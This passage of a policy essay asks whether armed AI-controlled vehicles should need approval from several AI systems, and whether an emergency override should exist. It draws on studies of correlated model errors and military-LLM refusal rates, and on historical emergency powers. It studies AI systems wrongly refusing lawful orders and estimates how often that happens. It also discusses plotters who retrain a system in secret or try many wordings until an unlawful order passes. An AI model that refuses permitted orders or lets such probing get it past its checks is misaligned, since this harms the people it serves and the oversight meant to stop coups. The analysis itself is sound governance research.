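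*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the most relevant test. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, so a concurrence rule could catch many errors that a majority would miss, although every mistaken objection would also act as a veto.

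Whether the vetoes stop an unlawful order depends on how often every system approves it by mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures the nearest equivalent, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In each of two tests, fifteen models from nine providers all failed on the same questions, about 3 per cent of the total. A pool of 67 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems. Any three of the fifteen models would fail together at least as often as all fifteen, and probably more often.

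Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of order. In one city, all three AI systems, A, B and C, misjudge the first kind, while A alone misjudges the second, B alone the third and C alone the fourth. In another city, A and B misjudge the first kind, A and C the second, B and C the third, and nobody the fourth. In both cities each system is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so testing the systems in pairs would not distinguish the cities. But all three fail together on a quarter of orders in the first city and never in the second.

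Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In the main test *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three would be equivalent to about 1.7, and any number of similar judges to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges, so a few of these errors may be reasonable readings.

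Choosing different models makes their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed for their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But buying from different companies is not enough, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, companies train on overlapping public data and adapt common base models. It recommends measuring independence and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

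*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests one way to choose models. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer open-ended prompts, then measured how many patterns each pair's answers shared by testing how much better a program compressed them together than separately. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, which still failed together more often than chance would predict.

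None of these studies measured the chance that plotters could capture armed AI systems, and the 0.03 in the calculation is only an illustration. The real figure could be much higher, because plotters can choose their questions. If 3 per cent of wordings for an unlawful order got past all three systems, and each attempt were independent, someone who could try fifty wordings in private would have a 78 per cent chance of finding one that worked. That chance would be much lower if every attempt alerted parliament. But shared errors are weak evidence about the risk from bribery, because an engineer who secretly retrains A does not also retrain B by doing so.

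### Plotters who would not try hard

The weakest-path argument assumes a determined plotter, but many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who act only when seizing power is easy. For this reason, Forethought suggests that safeguards might prevent most coup attempts even if a determined person could remove them.

Suppose that of a hundred commanders who would like to seize power, eighty would try only if the vehicles obeyed them without anyone else's consent. Another fifteen would go as far as corrupting one official, and the last five would go as far as corrupting three AI systems. Without vetoes, all hundred would try. With vetoes and a lone official who can override them, twenty would try, and without the override, five would. The override quadruples the number who would try, but the vetoes still deter eighty. On these numbers, an override that is much easier to capture than the AI systems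 badly weakens the protection but doesn't destroy it.

Forethought offers this as a reason for hope but does not estimate how many usurpers are opportunists. De Bruin found that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, which gives some reason for doubt, although soldiers' resentment of rival forces may have hidden a deterrent effect.

The reply also works better for some barriers than for others. To retrain A in secret, a plotter must recruit engineers and risk prison before he knows whether the plan will work, which should deter an opportunist. An override is lawful and ready to use. If H and E happen to be political allies when a crisis begins, they already have the easy opportunity that Forethought hopes to prevent. Such an opportunity is less likely if the key requires the consent of people who are seldom on the same side, such as the leaders of rival parties, than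 if the president appoints every keyholder.

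## The rigidity argument, premise by premise

According to the rigidity argument, if a city did without an override because plotters could capture one, the arrangement would not last. The argument has four premises: (1) some crisis will bring a wrong refusal, or a delay that does too much harm; (2) the people responsible for the city will not accept the loss; (3) they will have some way around the vetoes; and (4) what they improvise will be worse than a planned override, because it will have no limits, record or end date and will set a precedent.

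### Machiavelli and Rossiter

The argument goes back at least to Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy*, written between 1514 and 1519, in the chapter *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. He observes that no council or magistrate in a republic can do everything alone, and that getting several people to agree takes time, which is dangerous when a threat is urgent. A republic with no quick lawful procedure must then either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to save itself. Breaking them may do good at the time, but people get used to it, and later somebody uses the same excuse to break them for a bad purpose. Machiavelli concludes that the laws should provide a remedy for every emergency in advance.

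His main example is the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man command for a limited time. He also praises Venice, where a few citizens could act in urgent cases without consulting anyone else if they all agreed. The Venetian override was therefore also a concurrence rule, but with fewer members.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), examined emergency government in the United States, Britain, France and the German republic of 1919 to 1933. He uses the term "constitutional dictatorship" for every kind of temporary emergency power, from martial law to statutes that let a cabinet legislate by decree. He argues that democratic government suits peaceful conditions but often cannot cope with a great crisis, so it must temporarily take more power and leave its citizens fewer rights. In his view, the only proper purpose of this is to end the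 crisis and restore normal government. Rossiter calls it an "inescapable truth" that no government can survive without dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake.

He also set eleven conditions for using such powers. Someone other than the person who will hold them should decide when they begin and end. The government should set out at the start how they will end, ground them in law, take no permanent measures under them, and hold officials responsible afterwards for what they did. A legislature can write conditions like these into an override, but not into a bypass that nobody has thought of yet.

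### How often the vetoes would block a lawful order

Suppose that each of *k* AI systems wrongly refuses a lawful order with chance *f*, independently of the others. A concurrence rule fails if any of them refuses, so:

chance of a wrong refusal = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Adding vetoes makes the force harder to capture but also easier to obstruct. If each system independently blocks a lawful order with probability *f* = 0.02, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 5.9 per cent for three systems and 9.6 per cent for five. For three systems to block no more lawful orders than one, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0067, a third of its original value.

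A crisis usually requires more than one order. If the three systems judge each order independently, there is a 45 per cent chance that they block at least one of ten.

| Each system's chance of a wrong refusal (*f*) | Three systems, one order | Five systems, one order | Three systems, ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 5.9% | 9.6% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 22.6% | 79% |

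If a real emergency comes in one year out of ten and requires ten orders, with *f* = 0.02 a wrong refusal will disrupt the response in about 4.5 per cent of years. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one disruption is about 75 per cent.

These figures assume independent errors. If the systems tend to misjudge the same orders, the chance of a wrong refusal on a single order falls towards 2 per cent, the rate for one system. Variety among the systems protects the city against a shared flaw, but it also increases the number of lawful orders that some system will block.

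The real value of *f* is uncertain. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. No model declined more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and many declined none. The refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may engage or how they must handle detainees, and words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some models' filters against violence.

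A system can also block a lawful order by getting the rules wrong. The best models in the same test scored 95.4 per cent and the worst 81.1 per cent. In a sample question about civilian casualties, one of the two wrong answers would forbid a lawful attack and the other would allow an unlawful one. If half of the best models' errors would forbid lawful actions, *f* would be about 0.023.

A second test found far higher refusal rates. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models, which each refused between 25.8 and 98.2 per cent of them. Even at the lowest rate, three independent systems would block 59 per cent of lawful orders. But the veterans had chosen questions that a model was likely to refuse, and the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military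 models. DeepSeek R1, the model with the lowest rate, refused fewer than one question in fifty in the other test. So *f* depends heavily on the questions asked, and an average over routine orders could hide a much higher rate in the few cases that matter most.

Neither test asked a model to approve or block a real order. A better test would use a large set of realistic orders that military lawyers had judged lawful, including some given amid contradictory reports during an attack.

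Even correct approvals can arrive too late, as Machiavelli feared. Suppose each system takes between zero and ten minutes to check an order, with every time equally likely. One system takes five minutes on average. If three check the order at the same time, the vehicles must wait for the slowest, which takes 7.5 minutes on average. If they check it in turn, the wait averages 15 minutes. An AI system might need only seconds, but the wait will be longer if it has to ask a human for more information.

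### Whether leaders would accept the loss

Rossiter predicts that any president or prime minister "true to his constitutional duty" will act illegally if the survival of the state requires it. His main example is Abraham Lincoln. In April 1861, early in the American Civil War, Lincoln authorised the army in several states to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention. Chief Justice Taney ruled that the president had no such power. Lincoln disregarded the ruling and later extended the suspension to the rest of the country.

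The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, largely agrees with this prediction. He quotes Francis Biddle, Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, as saying that the Constitution had never greatly bothered any wartime president. He also describes how, when the law did not let interrogators in Israel's General Security Service question terrorism suspects as they thought necessary, they used force anyway.

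These examples show that some leaders and officials break the rules in a crisis, but not how many do. Rossiter's prediction is also partly true by definition, since he could say that a leader who obeyed the law and let the state fall had failed in his duty. Historians are also more likely to notice a president who defies a court than one who complies and manages anyway. A fair test would list every time a court, legislature or other check blocked something that leaders considered urgent, and count how often they complied.

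AI vetoes might be easier to defy than a chief justice, because most refusals would probably be mistakes. Suppose a government gives 1,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the three systems block all ten. With *f* = 0.02, they would also block about 58 of the 990 lawful orders, so about 85 per cent of refusals would be wrong. Officers would soon learn to treat a refusal as a malfunction. This would make a bypass more likely in a real emergency, and would also help a plotter who wanted engineers to "repair" a system that had correctly refused him.

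### Whether they could get around the vetoes

Lincoln could ignore Taney because the army obeyed the president and the court had no soldiers. A constitutional rule cannot physically stop anyone, so this premise has nearly always been true of states. It might not be true of armed vehicles that cannot move until three AI systems approve, and history is a poor guide to whether it would be.

The government might still have other ways to act, such as sending human soldiers, using older vehicles without AI, or having engineers retrain or replace the system that refused. Some of these take time, and retraining the system by morning is no use if the rebels are an hour from parliament. But a government that survived would have a good reason to abolish the vetoes the following week, and most of the public might support it. So the premise is more plausible as a claim about the months after a crisis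 than about the crisis itself.

The city could test part of it by ordering a team of engineers to get the vehicles moving without B's consent and timing how long they take.

If the engineers found no way to do it, and the government had no other forces, the rigidity argument would fail because nobody could improvise anything. The city would then face the other half of Machiavelli's dilemma, in which it keeps its rules but might lose its parliament.

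### Whether a bypass is worse than an override

A planned override can name the people who may use it, expire after six hours and record every order. A ministry that retrains B in the middle of a crisis might include none of these safeguards, and B will stay retrained. The vehicles that B released on Monday to defend parliament would still be available for another purpose on Friday.

Bypasses are also easier to conceal. In 1987, an Israeli commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau reported on the illegal interrogations. It concluded that a legal system that claims to follow the law but refuses to acknowledge violations it knows about is open to a charge of hypocrisy. Gross adds that when the public finds out, it may lose respect for the rule and perhaps for the law in general.

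But an override is likely to be used more often, because it is lawful and readily available. Rossiter supported emergency powers, but he thought they had made dictatorship too easy in Germany, where Article 48 of the constitution let the president take emergency measures. According to the introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, German governments invoked the article 250 times in thirteen years. Gross describes a milder case in Israel, where officials often used emergency orders to send strikers back to work when nothing was urgent, because this was easier than negotiating.

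The total harm depends on the number of uses and the harm each one does. If one bypass does ten times as much damage as one use of the override, but officials use the override twenty times as often, the override does twice as much damage overall. Historians could compare how often governments used planned and improvised powers, how long each kind lasted, and how many left records. But these counts could not settle how much one secret bypass matters compared with twenty recorded overrides.

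The disagreement about precedent is sharper. Machiavelli thought that breaking a rule set a worse example than following a procedure that allows for emergencies. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson took nearly the opposite view in 1944, when the Court upheld a wartime military order against Japanese Americans. He argued in dissent that an unconstitutional military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but a court's approval of it would leave a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for any later government to use. On this view, an illegal act is safer than a legal one because nobody can cite it as law.

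Jackson's point assumes that an illegal order leaves nothing behind once it lapses. This is less true of machines. If engineers alter B illegally, the alteration outlasts the emergency unless someone reverses it, and a later government can use it without citing a precedent. On this point, AI vetoes fit Machiavelli's view better than Jackson's.

### Gross's case for breaking the rule openly

Gross accepts that governments will do what they think necessary in a crisis. Rather than have the law authorise this, he proposes that officials who face an extreme danger may act illegally if they openly admit what they have done. The public can then ratify the act, by re-electing them or through a law that protects them from liability, or leave them to face dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution. Gross argues that officials' uncertainty about the outcome discourages them from acting outside the law. If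 the law authorised an override, officials who used it would no longer face that uncertainty.

He illustrates the idea with a naval captain, George Little. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing from them as well. Little helped capture a Danish-flagged ship coming from France. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and that Little owed damages. Congress later reimbursed him. In 1815 Andrew Jackson, the general commanding in New Orleans, ignored a judge's writ and imprisoned the judge, who fined him $1,000. Congress repaid the fine, but only 29 years later.

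If Gross is right, the second and fourth premises of the rigidity argument could both be true and the city might still be better off without an override. Officials would have to justify going around the vetoes, so most would do it only if the danger were real.

Gross's model has several weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Forgiveness can become routine, as in the United States, where the government now almost always pays when its officials lose lawsuits over constitutional violations. Nothing forces officials to be candid. Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase exceeded his constitutional powers, but the admission that Gross quotes comes from a private letter. Gross also cites a critic who expects the political process to support almost anything a popular president does.

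For a city worried about coups, a more serious problem is that judgment comes after the act. Little and Jackson faced it because Congress and the courts were still there. A president who uses armed vehicles to close parliament will not have to answer to it. The prospect of being publicly judged should therefore restrain honest officials and perhaps cautious opportunists, but it would do little to restrain a plotter who expects to win.

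The model also requires that officials be physically able to break the rule. Captain Little could capture a ship illegally because his crew obeyed him. If no vehicle can move without B's approval, an official cannot send vehicles to save parliament without it, even if he is ready to risk prison. Engineers could leave a working bypass and the legislature could make using it a crime, but the plotters could use the bypass too.

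### Invented crises and borrowed authority

A leader may call a correct refusal wrong. If the law has an override, he can declare an emergency and use it, so critics may fairly say that the rigidity argument assumes that the emergency he declares is real. A defender can answer that he could use the same false emergency to justify a bypass. A bypass would probably be harder, since he would have to persuade engineers to break the law as well as persuade the public that the danger was real.

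Rossiter's answer is that the people who will hold the emergency powers should not be the ones who declare the emergency. But he admits that they seem to make this decision in practice even where the legislature formally makes it, especially if a disciplined majority supports them. He adds that Lincoln appointed himself and had no alternative.

Sincere leaders can also misjudge threats. Gross draws on psychological research to explain why governments overreact to violent threats. People judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it, and when an outcome is frightening enough they may ignore its probability. So a commander who honestly believes that B has made a mistake may be wrong. Officials would then report more wrong refusals than actually occur, and an independent review of past refusals would show how many more.

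A lawful override can also make a coup look legitimate. A writer before Machiavelli had blamed the Roman dictatorship for giving Caesar a respectable title for his tyranny. Machiavelli replied that Caesar would have found another title, because "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces." Machiavelli thought Rome was ruined because citizens held commands for too long and so gained an authority that nobody had freely given them.

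Even for human armies, this reply overlooks that a legal title gives each officer a reason to expect the others to obey. Machiavelli also assumed a people who were not yet corrupt, among whom no citizen could gather enough wealth and followers to abuse the office. His reply is weaker still for automated forces. If a vehicle obeys whoever presents a valid emergency authorisation, the title alone gives its holder control of the vehicle.

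### Losses worth bearing

One might accept that the vetoes will sometimes block a lawful order and still prefer no override, because a tyranny would be worse. Jefferson rejected this kind of reasoning in an 1810 letter that Gross quotes, writing that to lose the country by keeping strictly to its written laws would be to lose the laws as well. But few emergencies threaten the whole country. Rossiter's own list of crises that have justified extraordinary powers includes floods, droughts and great strikes, which a state can survive without armed vehicles.

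Defenders of the rigidity argument can reply that they are predicting what leaders will do, not judging what losses leaders ought to bear. If designers can remove the means of a bypass, that prediction matters less, and the city has to decide which loss it would rather risk.

Suppose that nobody can improvise a bypass, that an ordinary wrong refusal in an emergency does 1 unit of harm and a coup does 100, and that an override would correct every wrong refusal. On the earlier figures, wrong refusals in emergencies would cause about 0.045 units of harm a year. An override held by one official, with a 0.02 chance of capture each year, would add 2 units a year, so the city would do much better without it. A six-of-eight council whose members really were independent would add only 0.002 units and would be well worth having.

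The result changes if a wrong refusal can let a coup succeed, as when B keeps the defenders parked while rebels march on parliament. If every wrong refusal in an emergency had this effect, the vetoes would cause a loss of 4.5 units a year, and even the lone official would be worth the risk. On these numbers, he is worth it only if more than about 43 per cent of those wrong refusals would let the rebels take power. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the greater danger to the city is its own government or people trying to overthrow it.

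## What happened in states with and without emergency powers

The history of states with and without emergency overrides provides some evidence on both arguments. According to tradition, the Roman Republic had an override for more than four centuries before anyone used it to take lasting power. The German republic of 1919 also had one, but lasted only fourteen years. Poland let any member of its parliament block everything, but found a way around the rule.

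### The Roman dictatorship

Rome normally had two consuls, who held office for a year and could block each other. In an emergency, one of them could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, and the other magistrates then had to obey him. *Dictator* (2022), a review in the classics journal BMCR of a book by the historian Mark Wilson, describes the consul making the choice alone, at night. He normally chose somebody else, so the official who declared the emergency did not usually gain the emergency powers.

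Each dictator received a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and custom required him to resign when it was done. Many accounts add a six-month limit. Wilson doubts that this was a standing rule, because some dictators served longer, including Sulla, who would hardly have risked invalidating all his own acts by breaking a real limit.

Of the 66 dictators in Wilson's study, only one tried to stay beyond his mandate. That is a very good record for such a powerful office, but it is imperfect evidence. Roman historians wrote about the earliest dictators centuries later and may have idealised them. Some dictators also took office only to hold an election or perform a religious rite, so they had little power to abuse. Wilson attributes the good record to the dictator's isolation. A dictator faced the whole community alone and, until the first century BC, could not count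 on the personal loyalty of an army, though a reviewer of the study considers this last point debatable.

After about 200 BC the Romans stopped naming dictators, though they still faced many crises. They gave wars to commanders whose terms they could extend, which left at least one consul free to run elections at home. The senators also preferred to act as a body. A state can therefore reduce its need for an override by expanding its ordinary capacity.

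Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war. A popular assembly made him dictator by law, without a consul's nomination. The law also let him remake the constitution and approved what he had already done, including the killing of his political enemies. He resigned when he thought his reforms were complete. Caesar, who had also won power with an army, was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then for a term of ten years, and finally with no end date. Mark Antony abolished the office after Caesar's murder. When the Romans offered it to Augustus in 22 BC, he refused because he had found other ways to rule alone.

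Both men controlled the state by force before they became dictator, which fits Machiavelli's view that force had brought them the title. The dictatorship does not seem to have been Rome's weakest path as long as its armies obeyed the Republic. This is only limited reassurance for the city with armed vehicles, because the emergency key would give its holders a force of their own, and a Roman dictator was safe partly because he lacked one.

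### Article 48 in Germany

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures were necessary if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each measure, and the president had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, immediately. The Reichstag could cancel any measure by majority vote. However, the president also appointed the chancellor, so he could replace one who refused to sign. He could also dissolve the Reichstag to stop it from cancelling a measure, and the country could then wait up to sixty days for an election.

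More than half of the roughly 250 uses came under Friedrich Ebert, president until 1925. In November 1923, on the night that Hitler attempted a coup in Munich, Ebert used the article to give executive power over the country to the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt. Seeckt gave it up the following February, and the republic survived.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget measures, and Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag narrowly voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. In the election that September the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared the result of another election. By a commonly cited count, the Reichstag passed 98 laws and the president issued five emergency decrees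 in 1930, compared with five laws and 66 decrees in 1932.

The override also removed a check on the national government. Prussia, by far the largest German state, had the country's largest police force, under ministers loyal to the republic. In July 1932 Hindenburg used Article 48 to let Chancellor Franz von Papen take over the Prussian government. The ministers went to court instead of resisting with their police, and the court upheld much of the takeover. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police and soon added tens of thousands of Nazi paramilitaries and their allies as auxiliaries.

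An arsonist burned the Reichstag building on 27 February 1933. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights and let the national government take over the states. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. On 23 March, with every Communist deputy in custody, in hiding or shut out, and stormtroopers in the chamber, the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let the government make laws without it. *When Democracy Breaks*, a volume of case studies, classes Weimar Germany among the countries where democracy returned only after a foreign power defeated them and installed new institutions.

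This strongly supports the weakest-path argument, but Article 48 was only part of the cause. Hitler became chancellor by ordinary appointment. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of the seats, so the Reichstag could bring down governments but not form one. A defender of the rigidity argument could add that Brüning needed some way to pass a budget. Ebert and Hindenburg had the same text, so the contrast between them suggests that the article's effect depended heavily on who used it. A better text might still have helped. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring larger and larger majorities to renew an emergency, and such a rule would at least have put an end date on the February decree.

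### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

The cases of Rome and Germany are famous because of how they ended, so they are weak evidence of the usual result. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* (2024) that nine out of ten constitutions provide for emergency powers and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a year without an emergency, the chance in a year with one would be higher but still small, at 3.5 per cent.

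Their first version, a year earlier, put the figure at 59 per cent. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the two political scientists explain how they reached it. They measured democracy with the Varieties of Democracy Institute's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases of substantial erosion. They then matched these to records of declared emergencies and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. Where a significant decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they rest on only 54 declines, and the change between versions also suggests this.

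In one of their examples, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency after the failed coup of 2016 to root out those responsible. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The coup attempt was real, so an override for armed AI systems can pass any test of whether the danger exists and still let a leader do a great deal of damage afterwards.

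It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause decline or only accompany it. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse. A made-up example shows how numbers like theirs could arise even if emergencies were only a symptom. Suppose half of all democracies are calm, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of decline, and half are troubled, with a 4 per cent chance. Calm ones declare emergencies in 10 per cent of years and troubled ones in 40 per cent, and the emergencies have no effect. Decline would then begin in 3.4 per cent of the years with an emergency and 2.2 per cent of the years without one, so democracies would seem about 55 per cent more likely to decline under an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's controls should remove some of this distortion, but they can't remove the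 effect of troubles that nobody has measured.

Comparing emergencies with different causes is a better test, because a flood is less likely than a wave of protest to result from a government's weakness. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, used data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and compared each country with itself over time. Emergencies declared because of armed conflict or mass protest were associated with democratic decline. Those declared after terrorist attacks showed no effect, and those declared after natural disasters were associated with improvement.

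Declaring a disaster emergency was associated with a rise of 0.22 on a scale of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, while having a disaster at all was associated with a rise of only 0.013. This counts against the simplest version of the weakest-path argument, in which any available override is eventually used to seize power, because if emergency powers were enough to damage democracy, they should do so after floods too. But the 0.22 rise looks too large to take at face value, and something else about the countries that declare such emergencies probably explains most of the difference. Rydén and colleagues also give no figures for the other kinds of emergency.

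Emergency powers may do most harm when the emergency concerns the government's opponents, since they are the people who would otherwise resist the government. This is the relevant case for a city worried about coups. But even then, emergency powers may not be the main way democracy is weakened. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism could weaken a democracy more through a growing security apparatus and populist politics than through emergency powers.

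### Stricter rules and unlawful emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt score the design of emergency powers in each constitution on six points. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who can do so, who must agree and on what grounds. The other three concern what the government gains: whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media.

The powers a government gains by declaring an emergency seem to matter more than how difficult it is to declare one. In 122 countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, the two economists found that more people died, for a given number affected, where the constitution gave the government more emergency power. They suspect that governments used the powers for other purposes. But the result held whether or not the government had actually declared an emergency, and unused powers are unlikely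 to have caused deaths. Countries that handle disasters badly may simply be more likely to have constitutions that grant these powers. The book also reports that countries take longer to return to their previous condition after an emergency that gave the executive substantially more power.

These results support narrow overrides more than they support requiring more people to consent to an override. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classified 115, or 13 per cent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers during it or prolonged it past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament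 had to approve them.

The rigidity argument predicts that last result, since governments facing another veto may decide to go around it. But a simpler explanation is that a constitution with more requirements gives a government more ways to violate it. To support the rigidity argument, the data would need to show that governments skipped the second chamber in particular. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more unlawful emergencies where constitutions gave more grounds for declaring one, so loose rules did not produce obedience either.

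About 87 per cent of declarations were not classed as unlawful, which is evidence against the idea that leaders in a crisis ignore whatever stands in their way. But the sample contains only declared emergencies, so it leaves out leaders who gave up because they saw they would not get consent, and those who used another instrument instead. *State of Emergency* concludes that executive decrees can substitute for declared emergencies. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government issued so many presidential orders through quasi-emergency procedures that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A strict emergency clause may therefore prevent a government from declaring an emergency without much reducing its power.

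In early May 2020, during the pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at once. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that this time unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that both a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. Democratic governments may have felt more pressure to act fast, or their courts and journalists may have exposed more of the violations. Either way, many respectable governments broke their own rules when they thought lives depended on it, as Rossiter would have expected.

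### The Polish liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth (1569–1795) provides the best-known example of a veto with no ordinary override. Its parliament, the sejm, required unanimity. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could use the *liberum veto*, or free veto, to reject a measure and end the session. A session's laws could only pass as a whole, so his objection also cancelled everything the sejm had already agreed. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit, and the sejm broke up without passing anything.

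About 150 sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third ended without passing any laws. Failures became more common over time. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one sejm completed its work.

A single deputy could break up a sejm because of an honest mistake, a local grievance or a bribe. Suppose a chamber has 180 deputies and a foreign ambassador has a 1 per cent chance of bribing each of them, independently. His chance of bribing at least one is 84 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰). Foreign powers paid deputies to break up sejms, and in the 1760s Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the veto because it kept Poland weak by preventing sejms that broke up from voting taxes for a larger army.

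The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn association for a particular purpose, because a sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority vote. This procedure was accepted by custom and known in advance, so it resembled an override. It also resembled an improvised bypass, because no authority decided when an emergency justified it, and anyone with enough supporters or soldiers could start a confederation.

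Both reformers and foreign powers in Poland-Lithuania used confederated sejms, in which no single deputy could veto a decision. In 1768 a confederated sejm, meeting while Russian troops were in Warsaw, listed the liberum veto among the laws that nobody could change. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the sejm to approve their seizure of almost a third of the country. The sejm met under a confederation and ratified the treaties, although one deputy, Tadeusz Rejtan, tried to block the doorway with his body. Another confederated sejm opened in 1788 and, while many opponents were still away for Easter, passed the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. A rival confederation invited Russia to intervene, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest of the country.

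Poland's history confirms several premises of the rigidity argument. The veto blocked urgent business, and people found a way around it that had few limits on who could use it or for what. But the argument also implies that leaders will soon refuse to tolerate the harm, and Poles tolerated it for 139 years after Siciński's veto. Many nobles saw the veto as the guarantee of their freedom, and the foreign powers that benefited from it were strong enough to defend it. A bad rule can last if the people it helps can protect it. For the city with three AI systems, the comparable danger is a hostile state that has corrupted one of the systems and so has good reason to oppose any reform.

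The sejm's vote in 1773 also supports the weakest-path argument. A deputy's veto would have been a real obstacle to the treaties, but majority rule removed it. The obstacle might not have lasted anyway, since the three powers already occupied the land.

### Constitutions that are hard to amend

Finding out whether rigid rules generally break sooner requires comparing many countries. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) does this for whole constitutions. It records when nearly every national constitution since 1789 began and ended, then estimates how a constitution's features affected the risk that the country would replace it in a given year. The life expectancy of a constitution was about nineteen years.

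Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. Counting amendments is not enough to measure how easy a constitution is to amend, because turbulent politics can also lead to frequent amendments. The three scholars therefore estimated how much each formal procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, tended to affect the rate of amendment, and used those estimates to rate each constitution's flexibility. They argue, much as Machiavelli might have, that people who can't adjust their constitution when circumstances change replace it. The American constitution is an exception, since it is very hard to amend and has lasted since 1789, but judges have adapted it by reinterpreting its words.

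This is the broadest evidence for the rigidity argument, and it suggests that a concurrence rule that cannot be adjusted would not last as long as one that can. But countries whose citizens broadly agree may both write flexible constitutions and keep them, so that agreement could explain why those constitutions last. More importantly, the study measures how long a constitution survives, not how long any particular protection in it does. If a government amended the concurrence rule in its third year so that it no longer required A, B and C to agree, the constitution would count as a survivor even though the veto was gone.

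An amendment procedure is also slower than an override. The study supports letting a legislature correct the rules between crises, after it has seen a few wrong refusals. It provides little evidence on whether anyone should be able to override a veto during a crisis, such as a rebel advance.

### South Korea in December 2024

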